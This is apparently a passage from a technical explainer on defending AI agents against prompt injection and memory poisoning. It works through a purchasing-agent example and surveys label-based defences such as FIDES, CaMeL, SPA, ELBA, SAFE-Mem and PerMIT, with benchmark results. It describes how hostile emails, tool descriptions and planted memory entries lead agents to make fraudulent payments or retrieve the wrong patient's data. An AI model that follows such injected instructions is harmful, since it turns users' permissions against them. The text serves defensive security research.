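This can also go wrong in ordinary software, and the remedy is the same. The order service has to receive the limit and check it.

Many agents still lack these basic protections. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) observes that an agent typically has the same access to every tool, whether or not the task needs it. *AC4A* (2026) proposes an access-control framework for agents. It acknowledges that such a framework can't stop every threat, just as conventional access control can't stop phishing, but treats control over what an agent can reach as a prerequisite for the other defences.

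### Where agents differ from ordinary programs

An ordinary reordering program reads the count and places an order if it is below 20. The wording of a supplier's email cannot change what the program does. Spreadsheet macros and SQL injection are exceptions, because they let data change a program's behavior, but administrators can disable macros and programmers can largely prevent SQL injection. Prompt injection has no comparable fix. Zhou and Zhang write that conventional systems fix the sequence of calls in their code, while an agent determines the sequence as it runs, from text that mixes instructions with other people's data.

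An ordinary program normally uses its permissions only in the ways its programmer wrote down. For an agent, the developer should assume that anyone whose text the agent reads may prompt it to use any permission in its row of the access matrix. Unnecessary permissions are therefore more dangerous for an agent than for an ordinary program, which makes least privilege more important.

Agents often run under their users' identities, so they can do whatever the user can. A conventional word processor can also usually delete all of its user's documents, but it doesn't follow instructions written in the documents it opens, whereas an agent might. The solution is to give each agent its own account, and so its own row in the access matrix.

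Separate rows don't control what several agents do together. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, an agent allowed to buy one item delegates the job to two others, each of which is also allowed to buy one. Both stay within their limits, but the user gets two items. Conventional systems solve this by reserving part of a shared budget before each purchase. Retries are harder to handle because identifiers only help a service ignore exact repeats. An agent whose order times out may split it in two or try another supplier, so the new requests don't match the old one. The business would have to keep the money for the first order reserved until it knew whether that order had gone through.

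Another difference is that an agent's access needs are hard to list in advance. A developer can read an ordinary program's code, or watch it run, and write down which files it uses. *Systems Security Foundations* argues that a language model is more like all possible programs at once. Zhou and Zhang add that the permissions a task needs depend on how the agent chooses to do it. The purchasing agent could compare prices on the business's own computer, or it could send the whole order history to an outside analysis service. The second plan may really need every permission it asks for, but the task doesn't. If $A(\pi)$ is the set of permissions that plan $\pi$ needs and $G$ is the set the agent already has, they suggest looking among the plans that would do the job well enough for one with

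$$A(\pi) \subseteq G$$

The agent would ask for more only if it found none. This matters most for general assistants. The stock and purchasing agents have narrow jobs, and listing their permissions on the two records took four cells.

Finally, agents' mistakes look reasonable more often than those of conventional software, which often fails visibly by crashing or by putting letters where a number should be. When the stock agent enters 100 instead of 10, the entry passes every format check. Conventional software and clerks can also enter a wrong number unnoticed, which is why accountants compare records from different sources. But format checks catch fewer of an agent's mistakes.

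A check on where a value came from can do better. Zhou and colleagues had agents write 100 lists of references on topics in computer science. An ordinary agent, which searched the web and wrote the references itself, got the authors, year or identifier wrong in 19 of 1,002 references. Another agent could save only entries that its program had fetched from DBLP, a bibliography of computer science, and none of its 925 references had such an error. An invented identifier can have the right format, but the agent had no way to mark it as coming from DBLP. The business could use the same method to make sure the purchasing agent pays only account numbers copied from its list of suppliers, though this would not help if the list were wrong.

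### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data, passes the label on to anything derived from it, and checks the label before an action. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains that the usual integrity labels are trusted (T) and untrusted (U). A value derived from several others is trusted only if all of them are.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies this to agents. In the paper's simplest design, the agent's context has a single label. Once the agent reads an untrusted email, its whole context and everything the model produces from it become untrusted. The system then refuses any consequential tool call, such as a payment. Biba's low-water mark has the same problem.

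Their improved system, FIDES, stores the untrusted data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name, so the model can pass the data to a tool without reading it. For example, the purchasing agent could forward a supplier's email to the clerk under a rule that requires a trusted recipient but allows an untrusted message. If the agent needs to know something about the email, it can ask a second model, which has no tools, to answer in a fixed form such as yes or no, much as L3M does with its temporary agents. FIDES adds that form to the label, so a policy can let an untrusted yes or no affect a purchase while excluding untrusted free text.

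CaMeL, a 2025 system by Debenedetti and colleagues, works in a similar way. Girrens and Wang (2026) explain in *SPA* that one model turns the user's request into a program before it has seen any outside data, and a second model without tools reads the untrusted text. As the program runs, CaMeL labels each value with its source and who may receive it, and each tool has rules about which values it accepts. CaMeL calls these labels capabilities, although they are not tokens that grant access. The labels can express more than "trusted" and "untrusted", but the protection then depends on someone writing correct rules for every tool.

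Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks such as handling email and bank payments, with attacks hidden in the data that tools return. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack. When policies were enforced, it also completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent with GPT-4o and 16% more with o1, an early reasoning model. Without enforcement, hiding data in variables reduced the number of completed tasks by 6.3%.

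FIDES controls which data goes into a tool call, but untrusted or secret data may still affect which calls the agent makes, so it doesn't provide noninterference. Costa and colleagues chose this weaker guarantee because they thought full noninterference would rule out too many useful tasks.

### From a supplier's email to a blocked payment

Suppose the purchasing agent's order tool pays the supplier immediately and accepts only trusted inputs. The supplier sends its false claim that 30 of the 40 units are faulty:

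1. The email comes from outside, so its label is U.
2. The stock agent subtracts 30 from the trusted count of 40. The new count of 10 depends on the email, so its label is U.
3. The stock record stores both the number and the label. Without the label, the purchasing agent's harness couldn't tell this count from a trusted one.
4. The purchasing agent wants 40 units in stock, so it calculates 40 − 10 = 30. This quantity is also U.
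5. It asks the order tool for 30 units. The tool refuses, and no money leaves the business.

The quantity doesn't have to come from the email for the lie to work. The business might have a fixed instruction to order 30 units whenever the count falls below 20. The 30 is then trusted, but the decision to order depends on the untrusted count. SPA, the system that Girrens and Wang built, covers this case by including the condition $c$ under which a step runs. If T ranks above U and $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the step's inputs, the step's integrity is

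$$I(\text{step}) = \min\big(I(c),\, I(x_1),\, \dots,\, I(x_n)\big)$$

SPA would refuse the order. FIDES would allow it if its policy accepted an untrusted yes-or-no answer about whether the count was below 20, and the supplier needs only a yes. Zhou and Zhang warn that a source limited to one word can still make a decision it has no authority to make.

If the supplier was honest and 30 units really are cracked, the labels are the same, so the tool still refuses the order. The business has 10 usable units and, at five a day, runs out in two days. The label shows who could have influenced the number, which is the same whether or not the supplier is honest. If 99 in 100 such emails were honest, the rule would block 99 necessary orders for every fraudulent one.

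Each new count builds on the previous one, so a single untrusted correction also makes every later count untrusted, even if all later changes come from warehouse scanners. To clear the untrusted label, someone has to endorse the count, which means declaring that the business will trust it. A clerk who finds 10 good units on the shelf could do this, and the order would then go through.

### Planning before reading

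SPA goes further than FIDES by writing the entire plan before any tool runs. The plan can contain only six kinds of step, such as calling a tool, retrieving a stored value or choosing between two branches. A program tracks the labels through the plan and rejects it if any step would break a rule. The model gets no second attempt, so an attacker can't use error messages or tool results to shape a revised plan.

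SPA also keeps labels on stored values. In an example from Girrens and Wang, an agent saves an invoice on Monday that contains an attacker's bank account number. On Tuesday, the user asks it to pay the invoice. The model that writes Tuesday's plan receives a description of the stored invoice but not its contents, and the account number still has its low-integrity label when the program retrieves it.

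Girrens and Wang tested SPA with GPT-5.4-nano on the 97 tasks in AgentDojo and on AgentDojo-MQ, their version of AgentDojo that splits each task into several requests. The table compares SPA with and without its label checks, and both versions plan before reading.

| Benchmark | Attacks that succeeded (without → with labels) | Tasks completed when there was no attack |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 0.4% → 0.0% | 53.0% → 29.0% |
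| AgentDojo-MQ | 0.3% → 0.2% | 62.5% → 35.3% |

Without labels, only four of 949 attacks on AgentDojo succeeded. Adding labels stopped those four but reduced the number of completed tasks by almost half. SPA rejected about 53% of plans, usually because they passed untrusted data to a tool that required trusted input. The low success rate without labels may be due to planning first, the model's own resistance, or weak attacks, and the experiment can't separate these. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that it hardly tests delayed attacks. Even when they showed stored values to the planner, only 0.6% of attacks succeeded.

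A tool's description can also contain an attack, so SPA has a stricter mode that plans without seeing which tools are installed and matches the plan to them afterwards. About three quarters of those plans failed at the matching stage, and even without label checks, only 14.1% of tasks succeeded.

Planning first would suit a purchasing agent that does the same thing every morning. It would be awkward for one that has to react to a discontinued part, because the agent can't change its plan after reading the price list.

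### Checking programs as the agent writes them

Language-Based Agent Control lets an agent read before it plans. The agent acts by writing short programs in Haskell, a programming language with strict types, and a checker rejects any program whose type doesn't fit the policy. An agent can read a result and then start a subagent that writes the next program, under the same rules or tighter ones.

For information flow, Zhou and colleagues use an existing Haskell library called LIO, which tracks a label for the running program and lowers the label's integrity when the program reads untrusted data. To avoid losing permissions this way, the agent can have a subagent do the reading. The subagent's integrity drops and it returns a sealed result, while the main agent keeps its integrity level. The purchasing agent could use this to send the clerk a summary of a supplier's email, but it still couldn't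 use a sealed quantity in an order that required trusted input.

Zhou and colleagues tested ELBA, their implementation, on the part of AgentDojo that simulates the chat service Slack. None of the benchmark's attacks succeeded on any of four recent models, even with no policy. Because real attackers adapt, the team then changed the software to make every subagent follow any injected instruction it received. Each figure in the table is out of 735 runs.

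| Model | Injections resisted (no policy → policy) | Tasks completed (no policy → policy) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 425 → 735 | 523 → 351 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 460 → 735 | 557 → 312 |
| GPT-5.4 | 621 → 735 | 558 → 338 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 540 → 735 | 494 → 294 |

This is better evidence for labels than SPA's results, because it shows what labels do after an attack has got past the model. The policies reduced the share of injections that succeeded from between 16% and 42% to zero, but the agents also completed about a third to nearly half fewer tasks.

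CaMeL did worse than ELBA on the same part of AgentDojo. With policies on and no attacks, CaMeL completed 4 to 6 of the 21 tasks, depending on the model, while ELBA completed 8 to 10. With policies off, the gap was much smaller, with CaMeL completing 13 to 17 and ELBA 14 to 18. ELBA took about three times as long, because its agents call the model again as they learn more. ELBA's own researchers ran these tests, and 21 tasks are too few to measure the gap precisely. ELBA's lead with policies on was clearer, however, in the larger set of runs with attacks.

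### Labels on shared memory

Two 2026 systems use labels to control what an agent may do with an entry in its memory. *SAFE-Mem* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that a claim can be acceptable for one use and dangerous for another. For example, a supplier might write, "Your company has approved us for payment without checks." The purchasing agent may need to report the claim, but it shouldn't treat it as permission.

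SAFE-Mem ranks claims by how much they can affect an agent's conduct, from description through attribute (a fact about someone or something), preference and rule up to permission. Each claim gets a kind, which is what it claims to be, and an authority, which is the highest kind its source can establish. The system uses the lower of the two:

$$\text{level} = \min(\text{kind}, \text{authority})$$

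An outside document has only the authority of a description, even when, like the supplier's sentence, it is worded as a permission. The memory therefore returns that sentence when the agent looks up what the supplier said, but withholds it when the agent looks up whether it may skip a check. A third label, scope, records whom a claim's authority covers, so that one user can't grant permissions on behalf of another.

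Li and colleagues tested this on MPBench, a collection of memory attacks and harmless requests. "Recall" is how often the agent gave the right answer when a user had explicitly asked it to remember something. These are the results with the model GPT-5.6-terra:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 75.9% |
| TMA-NM (Louck's system) | 2.7% | 9.6% |
| SAFE-Mem | 2.6% | 86.3% |

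With GPT-4o-mini, SAFE-Mem reduced the attack success rate from 49.8% to 6.2%, with recall of 85.9%. Recall was higher than with no defence, probably because SAFE-Mem stores people's original wording and retrieves up to eight items, while the other systems retrieve four. TMA-NM had low recall because Li and colleagues had it withhold everything derived from outside content. When they had it guard only security-relevant values, 39.4% of attacks succeeded.

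The scope label is particularly useful in a shared memory. In a test with medical records, a malicious user planted entries to make the agent retrieve the wrong patient's data for another user. The agent wrote code for the wrong patient in 72.4% of cases, but SAFE-Mem blocked all of it from running. Without the scope check, 44.4% of the attacks ran. Giving each user a separate memory also stopped every attack, but it removed 71.4% of the entries that harmless questions would have retrieved, compared with 2.0% for SAFE-Mem.

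SAFE-Mem isn't designed to stop a false claim that doesn't rely on someone else's authority. The supplier's lie about a faulty batch is close to this, because the supplier is only making a claim about its own goods.

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) keeps untrusted memory away from the main agent. A separate model with no tools searches the memory and gives the main agent a handle, which refers to an entry without revealing its text. To read the entry or use it in a sensitive tool call, the agent must go through a confirmation gate. The gate displays the exact value, its source and the user's original instruction, and a person or another model accepts or rejects the value. Jiang and colleagues prove that, under this design, every value that reaches a sensitive tool is one the user typed or confirmed for that tool.

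A confirmation covers a value and a tool, but not the task, the time or the other details of the call. If the clerk confirms the number 30 for the order tool, the purchasing agent can use 30 again in a later order for a different part without another confirmation. Santos-Grueiro's commit-time check is stricter, because each approval covers one exact change. Jiang and colleagues also note that "trusted" describes where a value came from and who authorized it, not whether it is correct.

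PerMIT was tested with four models on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark in which an attack planted in one session takes effect in a later one. No attack succeeded when the agent's own model acted as the gate, deciding what to confirm. Usefulness, averaged over seven abilities on a scale of 0 to 100, was between 79 and 90, compared with 86 to 96 for a gate that always decided correctly. With no defence, between 0% and 80% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model and the type of memory. When the gate accepted everything, at most 10% succeeded, so much of the protection in this test came from the rest of the design.

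PerMIT can also share confirmations between users. In one experiment, groups of up to 90 agents built a common store of advice for telephone support, and an entry became available without further checks once ten agents had endorsed it. Jiang and colleagues submitted 12 entries containing attacks, and none received ten endorsements. The same family of models wrote and reviewed the entries in each group. In simulations, reviewers that made the same mistakes were more likely to approve a poisoned entry, so Jiang and colleagues recommend choosing reviewers from different models and users.
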